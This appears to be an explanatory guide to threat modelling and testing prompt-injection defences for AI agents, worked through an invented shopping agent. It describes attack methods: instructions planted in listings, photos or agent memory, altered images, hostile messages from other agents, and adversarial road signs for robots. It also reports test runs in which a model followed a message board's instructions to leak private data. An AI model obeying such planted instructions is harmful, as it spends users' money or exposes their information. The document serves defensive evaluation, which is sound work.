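An agent that stores notes between sessions can carry an instruction from one task to another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks by the time between planting and harm. The harm can occur within one call to the model, later in the same session, or in a future session after the agent has saved the instruction. A further class covers gradual drift and triggers hidden in the model's parameters, which are outside the scope of adversarial inputs.

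Attacks across sessions are difficult to detect because the planting looks like an ordinary write to memory and the harm begins with an ordinary read. No single session contains both. They can also do more damage than a test of one session suggests. Suppose an agent obeys a planted instruction immediately 2% of the time but saves it to memory 20% of the time. If it then recalls the saved instruction in ten later sessions and obeys it 2% of the time in each, the chance of at least one delayed success is

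$$0.20\times(1-0.98^{10})\approx 3.7\%$$

which is almost twice the immediate rate. The numbers are invented, but a test that ended with the first session would miss the larger part of the risk.

Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions. One attack in the survey, MINJA, wrote to an agent's memory 98.2% of the time using only ordinary queries. That figure measures how often the attack planted a memory, not how often the memory later caused harm, and it assumes an attacker who can talk to the agent. A seller with one listing would first need the agent to visit the page and decide to remember something on it. An evaluator can test this by letting the agent read the attack in one session, deleting the attack from the environment, and giving the agent unrelated tasks in later sessions.

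### Messages from other agents

The marketplace's sellers may also have agents that negotiate with the buyer's agent. A message from another agent is third-party content like any other, but models may trust it more. OpenAI tested this with a simulated message board that urged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of them and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them.

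This is encouraging for Astra, but the board's messages were posted before each run began. A seller's agent could instead read each reply and change its approach, like the attackers in multi-turn jailbreaks. OpenAI also notes that its measurements don't cover communication between agents working for the same user. This may be an easier route for an attacker, since an agent that has read a hostile page can pass the page's instruction to another agent as a request from a fellow agent.

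### Robots

An attacker can target a robot through anything its sensors pick up, such as a printed sign or a spoken command. Wang and colleagues tested their attack on a small commercial vehicle whose instructions required it to obey traffic rules. A text command to drive past a stop sign worked in four of ten runs, and the same command combined with an altered sign worked in nine. The researchers gave the command as the vehicle's user, so the result doesn't show what a stranger could do with only a sign. Ten runs of one situation also leave a wide margin of error.

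Small samples will remain a problem in tests on physical robots. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), points out that real attempts take time, equipment and supervision, and that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its plan. Testers can reset a website after every attempt, but they can't undo physical damage. Ten physical trials without a successful attack are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, and about 60 such trials are needed to bring that limit below 5%. Simulation can help to find attacks worth trying, but claims about a defence should rest on physical trials.

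### Values for agents

The ten later sessions and 60 physical trials below are judgements. Published work offers little guidance on either.

| Field | Web, computer-use or coding agent | Agent with memory or contact with other agents | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker position | Third party who controls one listing, image, email or file | The same, or the operator of another agent | Third party who places an object or plays a sound nearby |
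| Goal | A named action, such as a payment, data leak or deletion | The same action in a later session or after a message | A named movement, or a failure to stop |
| Input limits | Any text and any image in the attacker's own area, at the product's real screen size; a perturbation budget only if people inspect the content | The same; remove the planted content before later sessions | One object or sound; state distance, angle and lighting |
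| Knowledge | Full description of the defence; white-box access to public components, black-box access to the rest; typical requests but not the user's exact words | The same, plus how the agent stores and retrieves notes | The same, plus the robot's usual route or task |
| Computing power | Unlimited; report what successful attacks used | Unlimited; report what successful attacks used | Unlimited for preparation |
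| Interaction length | Results at 1, 10 and *k* attempts, with attacks tuned on the tested version; each run continues to the end of the task | One planting session, then ten unrelated sessions; other agents may adapt their messages | At least 60 physical trials, after a search in simulation |
| Success criterion | The final state shows the action, and a run without the attack does not; report results by stage and by scenario, and exposure separately | The same; also report how often the agent stores or passes on the instruction | Sensors or observers record the movement; report damage and whether the robot recovered |

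## Writing and testing a threat model for one system

An evaluator who tests a real product has to replace the general values for that type of product with values specific to it. The target in this example is Pannier 2.1, an invented shopping agent in the marketplace's phone app. A buyer says something like "find me a road bike with a 56-centimetre frame for under $150". Pannier searches the site, reads descriptions and photos, and pays for the item it chooses. It may spend up to $200 per task without asking the buyer.

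Pannier has four parts. A public speech recogniser turns the request into text. A private filter checks each description and photo for planted instructions. A closed multimodal model, which the marketplace rents through an API, reads what the filter lets through and chooses the actions. A payment tool refuses any payment that would take the task over $200. This limit is a fixed rule, so nothing in a listing can change it. Pannier keeps no memory between tasks.

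### Official guidance on what to write down

The most direct official guidance comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, ideally with the attackers and assumptions considered.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either collecting or checking it.
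4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

The first step is to restate a policy as a requirement that a test can show is unmet. For example, "Sellers may not manipulate the agent" becomes "the safeguards must prevent a listing from making Pannier buy an item that doesn't meet the buyer's request". In the second step, AISI separates safeguards that stop harmful behaviour by the system, safeguards that keep attackers from reaching it, and measures that keep both effective over time. Pannier's filter and payment cap belong to the first group, and the card check for new buyers' accounts belongs to the second. The marketplace has no measures in the third group yet, which is useful to know before the test.

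AISI wrote these steps for misuse by users. They work equally well for a seller who attacks a buyer, but a company that follows them literally might never consider the seller.

Evaluators can use the vocabulary in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. It distinguishes "query access", which lets an attacker send inputs to the model, from "resource control", which lets an attacker change documents or web pages that the model will read. Pannier's seller has resource control over one listing and can get query access by opening a buyer's account. By design, the taxonomy does not specify how much risk an organisation should accept.

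In November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor, which is open for comment until 18 December. According to NIST's bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and includes a new index of them, so anyone writing a threat model for an agent should check their labels against the final version.

### Two compact schemas

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) propose a threat model for distillation attacks, in which an attacker queries a model through an API and trains a cheaper "student" model on its answers. They describe the attacker with a tuple (*Q*, *D*, *P*). The query budget *Q* is the total number of calls, and the data budget *D* is the number of different prompts the attacker has. The interface profile *P* lists the input channels, the processing that the provider applies to the model's output,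 and the information the attacker gets back. The threat model does not count what the attacker computes on their own machines.

Their case study is a defence that changes the model's choice of words so that students learn less from its answers. Its designers had tested it on 5,231 maths problems with one query each. Students lost about 40% of their accuracy, and the defended model itself lost about 20%. Libon and colleagues then made the attacker slightly stronger:

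- Deleting repeated passages from the answers required no extra queries and already recovered much of the loss.
- With twice as many queries as problems, students recovered almost completely at the three mildest of five settings.
- Some APIs let the customer write the start of the model's answer. Starting every answer with the word "First" added about five percentage points, and with enough queries the students almost fully recovered at all five settings.

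The defence therefore looks effective or nearly useless depending on two entries that its designers had not specified. Libon and colleagues also suggest that *Q*, the number of queries an attacker gets, should be at least the number an honest customer would need, given how often the defence spoils an answer.

Pannier's threat model needs the attacker's position and goal. This tuple leaves them out because in distillation the attacker is always a customer who wants to train a student model. The tuple also has no entry for what happens to inputs before they reach the model. Pannier shrinks photos and transcribes speech, and either step could destroy an attack or make one possible. The data budget matters less for photos, because a program can make a thousand slightly different photos of one bicycle in seconds, whereas good maths problems take a lot of work to write.

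Chu, who surveyed attacks on agents, uses four labels instead:

| Label | Possible values | Pannier's malicious seller |
|---|---|---|
| Position | External, semi-trusted principal (such as a user), supply chain | External, but semi-trusted when using a buyer's account |
| Knowledge | Black-box, grey-box, white-box | Grey-box |
| Goal | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Integrity |
| Persistence | One-shot, persistent | Persistent |

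These labels are useful for sorting attacks, but they include no numbers and don't specify the input channel. "External, grey-box, integrity, persistent" also describes a visitor who plays a recording near the buyer's phone every evening to make Pannier buy something. A tester given only the labels wouldn't know whether to prepare photos or sounds.

Chu also divides agents into layers and argues that a defence that reads only one layer's data can't detect an attack confined to another. For multimodal agents, the layers need to be divided further by modality. A listing's description and photos reach Pannier through the same layer, as content that a tool returns, but a filter that reads only text would miss an instruction written in a photo.

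### The malicious seller, field by field

The full threat model has twelve fields instead of the seven in the first section. The version, the active safeguards and the exclusions are new, and the channel and the feedback now have their own rows.

| Field | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Pannier 2.1, with a dated version of the rented model, the filter and the app settings | A change to any of them can change the result |
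| Asset and goal | The buyer's money; the seller wants a sale that the buyer's request rules out | Payment is the agent's most harmful action, and the seller profits from it |
| Position | Third party with one listing and one buyer's account | Anyone can open both, but each buyer's account needs its own verified payment card |
| Channel | The description and up to eight photos | Pannier reads nothing else that the seller controls |
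| Input limits | Any text and any photos that pass for a normal listing; visible writing allowed; no perturbation budget; truthful size, price and category | Other shoppers can report a strange listing, but nobody has the original photos to compare |
| Knowledge | Full description of the defence; white-box access to the speech recogniser and to open image encoders; only answers from the model and filter; common requests but not the victim's words | The recogniser is public, designs leak, and sellers can't hear buyers |
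| Computing power | Unlimited; report what successful attacks used | The test should show whether the defence holds, whatever it costs to break |
| Attempts | 600 practice tasks, then ten versions of the listing | The app allows 20 tasks a day, the site allows new photos every three days, and the claim covers 30 days |
| Feedback | Everything Pannier shows the buyer during practice; afterwards, only whether the item sold | The site reports sales to sellers but not buyers' conversations |
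| Success criterion | The payment record shows that Pannier bought the item although its listed size, price or category fails the request; it doesn't buy the item from an ordinary listing | This leaves out ordinary fraud and ordinary mistakes |
| Active safeguards | Filter and payment cap on; no confirmation below $200; account suspension left out | These are the deployed settings, and nobody has measured how quickly the marketplace suspends attackers |
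| Exclusions | Fraud that would fool a person, sounds near the phone, stolen accounts, tampering with training, cooperating sellers | Each needs a different test or a different defence |

The attack succeeds if something in the photos or description leads Pannier to buy a bicycle that a person reading the same page would have avoided. Suppose the buyer wants a 56-centimetre frame and the seller has a 48-centimetre one. If the seller entered 56 in the size field and shipped the small frame, that would be ordinary fraud, and a careful person would have bought the bicycle too. In the test, the size field is therefore set to 48.

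Pannier may also buy the wrong bicycle without any attack, for instance if the speech recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty". The tester therefore runs each request the same number of times with an ordinary version of the listing. If Pannier buys the item in any of those runs, the scenario counts as an ordinary mistake. The results should include the number of such scenarios, because a defence is hardly successful if the agent buys the wrong item anyway.

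The 600 practice tasks follow the minimum that Libon and colleagues suggest, since the seller gets exactly what the app offers an honest buyer. The card check is the weakest reason in the table because a seller with nine friends has ten accounts, and the test should include that case.

### When the buyer is the attacker

Now suppose the attacker is the buyer, who wants Pannier to order prescription tablets. The marketplace bans them, but its checks missed a listing. The version, computing power and active safeguards stay the same, but the rest of the threat model changes.

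| Field | Malicious buyer |
|---|---|
| Asset and goal | The marketplace's compliance with the law; the buyer wants a banned item |
| Position | Registered user, possibly with the seller's help |
| Channel | The microphone, plus the listing |
| Input limits | Any voice, language or sound; the listing must still get past the site's checks |
| Knowledge | As before, plus the exact request, which the attacker writes |
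| Attempts | 600 live tasks, each with the app's maximum of 15 spoken turns; results at 1, 10 and 600 |
| Feedback | Every reply, refusal and purchase |
| Success criterion | The payment record shows a purchase from a fixed list of banned items |
| Exclusions | As before, except that the seller may cooperate |

The buyer also controls the listing, because the seller of the tablets wants the sale and will rewrite the description for the buyer. The comparison with an ordinary listing no longer makes sense. If Pannier orders the tablets after a plain request, the buyer didn't need an attack, but the tester should still count the purchase as a success.

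The $200 cap limits how much a buyer can lose to a dishonest seller, but it does little to stop a buyer who wants to spend their own money on a $30 box of tablets.

Chu's three goals don't describe this buyer very well. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth, "misuse enablement", for attackers who want to get around the owner's restrictions, as this buyer clearly does.

### From the threat model to a test plan

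In the seller example, the evaluator draws 200 spoken requests at random from those that real buyers have made and agreed to share. The attack team may use 50 to develop its attacks. The other 150 are for the test, and the team learns only the product category of each, such as bicycles. The test should use the original recordings, because typed requests would leave out the speech recogniser's errors.

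This division follows *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in January 2025. CAISI tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tasks such as handling email and files. Its testers and colleagues from AISI developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in one simulated workplace, then ran them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in three other environments, covering travel, banking and team chat, so an attacker may not need to know exactly what the victim will ask.

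The model is old, but the method still applies. For Pannier, the attack team should prepare at least four kinds of listing:

- plain instructions written in the description or across a photo, which need no skill;
- photos altered on open image encoders so that the model mistakes the item for a different one;
- instructions split between the description and the photos;
- listings that human testers and an attacker model refine against the filter during the 600 practice tasks.

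For each test request, the team then posts up to ten versions of a listing, starting with the most promising. That makes at most 1,500 attack runs and the same number of runs with ordinary listings. The tester opens the listing for Pannier in every run, so the result is the attack's success rate when Pannier is exposed to the listing.

#### One stronger attacker

A second attack team should get advantages that the real seller probably lacks, to show how much margin the defence has. For Pannier, this team has ten buyers' accounts, which allow 6,000 practice tasks. It also receives the filter's numerical score for every listing and the exact wording of each request. It works on the same 150 requests as the first team, and the two teams share nothing with each other.

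If the stronger team succeeds on two requests, the defence has a comfortable margin. If it succeeds on 60, the defence did well against the ordinary seller only because that seller lacked one of the stronger team's advantages, and the evaluator can find out which by withdrawing them one at a time. The stronger team also makes up for a weakness in the main test, where the first team had to spread its 600 practice tasks over many kinds of product, while a real seller can spend them all on bicycles.

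Libon and colleagues recommend reporting several such points for any new defence. One extra attacker is the minimum, and adding it takes less work than writing a second full threat model because only three entries change.

#### Harmless tasks

A filter that blocked every photo would pass the attack test, so the evaluator also gives Pannier ordinary requests with ordinary listings, including photos that contain harmless text such as "free delivery". The evaluator then counts how many of these requests Pannier completes with and without the filter.

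This part needs more tasks than the attack test. Suppose Pannier completes 80% of tasks without the filter and 74% with it. With separate samples of 150 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 9.5 percentage points, so the six-point loss could be due to chance. With 1,000 tasks in each sample, the margin is about 3.7 points, so the loss is clear. These runs take little work because nobody has to design an attack.

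Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting such results on one graph, with robustness on one axis and usefulness on the other. A new filter is a definite improvement only if it does better on one axis and no worse on the other. If it blocks more attacks but also more legitimate bicycle listings, the marketplace has to weigh the added protection against the lost sales.

### What zero successes show

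Suppose the first team fails on all 150 requests. If the attack's true success rate on such requests were *p*, the probability of seeing no successes in *n* independent scenarios would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This gives a limit of 2.3% for the 129 browsing scenarios in which Anthropic's testers failed to break Claude Opus 5 with its safeguards in place, and just under 2.0% for Pannier's 150. A claim of "below 2%" needs at least 149 scenarios without a success. One success among the 150 would raise the limit to about 3.1%.

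The formula uses the number of independent scenarios, which is easy to overestimate. Every attack in the table fails, and the third row assumes that rewording a request never changes the outcome.

| What the tester ran | Runs | Independent scenarios | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 different requests | 150 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 129 different requests | 129 | 129 | 2.3% |
| 43 requests, each in three wordings | 129 | 43 | 6.7% |
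| 15 requests, each with ten attempts | 150 | 15 | 18.1% |

The limit also applies only to requests like those in the sample. If the 150 requests came from English speakers in quiet rooms, the limit doesn't cover a buyer who speaks Polish on a tram.

Most importantly, the 2% figure applies only to the attacks that the team ran. In CAISI's test, the existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the new attack 81%. Any reasonably large sample would have given a narrow confidence interval around the 11% that excluded 81%. Confidence limits account for sampling error but not for a weak attack team, so a report should describe the team's skills, time and methods next to the 2%.

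### Expected harm

A success rate doesn't tell the marketplace how much money is at risk. For one kind of harm, the expected loss over a period is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]=N\cdot e\cdot p\cdot \ell$$

where *N* is the number of tasks, *e* the share in which Pannier opens a hostile listing, *p* the success rate given exposure, and *ℓ* the average loss per success. With invented figures of 50,000 tasks a month and 0.4% exposure, Pannier opens hostile listings 200 times. At the upper limit of 2%, that leads to four wrong purchases, which cost at most $800 in total because of the payment cap. The 2% is on the high side for these attacks, since it allows ten versions of a listing and each buyer meets only one.

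The other numbers can easily be worse. If hostile sellers advertise very low prices and raise exposure to 4%, the expected loss rises to $8,000. If the stronger team succeeded on 30% of requests and a real seller were equally capable, even the original 0.4% exposure would cost up to $12,000 a month. Exposure is often the least certain factor, and the marketplace can estimate it by having people inspect a random sample of the listings Pannier opens.

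Multiplying the average success rate by the average price can mislead if success rates differ between cheap and expensive items. Suppose half of the exposures involve a $20 bell, for which the attack succeeds 8% of the time, and half involve a $200 bicycle, for which it succeeds 1% of the time. The average success rate is 4.5% and the average price is $110, which suggests a loss of $4.95 per exposure, but the true figure is $1.80. CAISI makes a similar point about its own tests. The average success rate across five attack goals was 57%, but the goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.

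The calculation doesn't work for the buyer who wants tablets, because the harm isn't a sum of money and depends on how many people would bother to try. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes an alternative for misuse. Testers estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, then model how many attackers that effort would put off. Because testing all the safeguards together is often impractical, they can test components separately and combine the results. This requires an assumption about whether the same attack can defeat several components, which deserves the same scrutiny as the measured rates.

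### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can compare any published claim with the test behind it, field by field. Each mismatch in the table makes the measured attack success rate higher or lower than the rate the claim is about.

| Mismatch | Example for Pannier | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Component tested, system claimed | The rented model without the filter | Too high |
| Component tested, system claimed | The filter's text check without any photos | Too low |
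| Limits that the real attacker doesn't face | Photos altered by at most 8/255 | Too low |
| Advantages that the real attacker lacks | The attacker knows the buyer's exact words | Too high |
| Safeguards switched off | No filter during the test | Too high |
| Safeguards on but unreported | A confirmation step that the product doesn't have | Too low |
| Attack set older than the defence | A public collection from 2024 | Too low |
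| Single attempts, persistent attacker claimed | One version of each listing | Too low |
| Loose success criterion | Any mention of the seller's instruction counts | Too high |
| Exposure guaranteed, all tasks claimed | The tester opens the hostile listing in every run | Too high |

The first two rows err in opposite directions because the parts left out of a test may stop an attack or let it in.

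A rate that is too high is the safer error. If Pannier resists an attacker who knows the buyer's exact words, it also resists one who doesn't. A rate that is too low can invalidate the claim, so a reviewer with little time should look for those rows first. The reviewer also shouldn't assume that a "too high" and a "too low" in the same test cancel out, because nobody has measured the size of either.

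### The claim in one sentence

"Pannier resists prompt injection" is too vague to test, and "Pannier blocks 100% of attacks" is false as soon as anyone finds an exception. The evidence supports this sentence:

> In tests on 150 randomly sampled spoken requests, with its filter and $200 payment cap switched on, Pannier 2.1 never bought an attacker's item whose listed size, price or category did not match the request. The attackers could try up to ten versions of a listing for each request. They had 600 practice tasks, saw only the model's and filter's answers, and did not know the request's wording. At 95% confidence, these attacks succeed on less than 2% of such requests when Pannier opens the listing.

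The sentence is clumsy, and the marketing department will want to shorten it. They will most likely cut "these attacks" and "when Pannier opens the listing", which would leave a claim that nobody tested.

The marketplace may want to go further and predict that no seller within the same limits can succeed on more than 2% of requests. The test can't prove this, but a critic can refute it at the same level of confidence by succeeding on at least seven of 150 fresh requests while staying within the limits. If the true rate were 2%, that many successes would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

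### Changes that require a new threat model

Some updates only require repeating the test. If the provider replaces the rented model or the marketplace retrains its filter, the attacker is still the same seller with the same listing, but the team has to tune its attacks again. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation measures weaknesses at one moment, and new attacks or improved abilities can change the result.

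Other changes make entries in the threat model false, and then the evaluator has to revise it before testing again.

| Change | Entries that no longer hold |
|---|---|
| New tool: Pannier can message sellers | Asset (the buyer's home address is now at risk), channel (the seller's replies), attempts and feedback (the seller can hold a conversation with Pannier) |
| Memory between tasks | Attempts and success criterion (a listing read today can cause a purchase next month) |
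| New modality: listings may include video | Channel, input limits and exclusions (the seller now controls sound as well as pictures) |
| Public weights for the rented model | Knowledge (white-box) and attempts (600 practice tasks no longer limit anyone) |

The last row can change without any decision by the marketplace, because another company owns the model. If that provider released a smaller model from the same family, it would also help the seller by improving transfer attacks. Someone at the marketplace therefore has to follow the provider's announcements.

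Small changes to settings can matter as much as new features. Libon and colleagues recommend another evaluation whenever the interface changes, and in their case study the decisive change was permission to write a single word. If Pannier let sellers upload photos at full resolution, fine details that the old resizing erased would reach the model. Moving the model onto the buyer's phone would change even more. Developers usually compress models for phones by storing their numbers with fewer bits, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that this can add weaknesses. A determined seller could also copy the parameters from their own phone.

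Official advice increasingly treats evaluation as a continuing task. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners recommend threat modelling, continuous monitoring and regular security assessments for agents, along with limits on what an agent may access. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it presents as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. AISI suggests monitoring risk constantly during deployment, for example by paying outsiders who report working attacks.

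For Pannier, the marketplace could rerun the 150 scenarios every month with newly tuned attacks and pay a reward for any listing that causes a wrong purchase. When someone earns the reward while staying within the seller's limits, the marketplace should improve the filter and test again. If the person used something the threat model excludes, such as a recording played near the phone, the marketplace should also write a threat model for that attacker.
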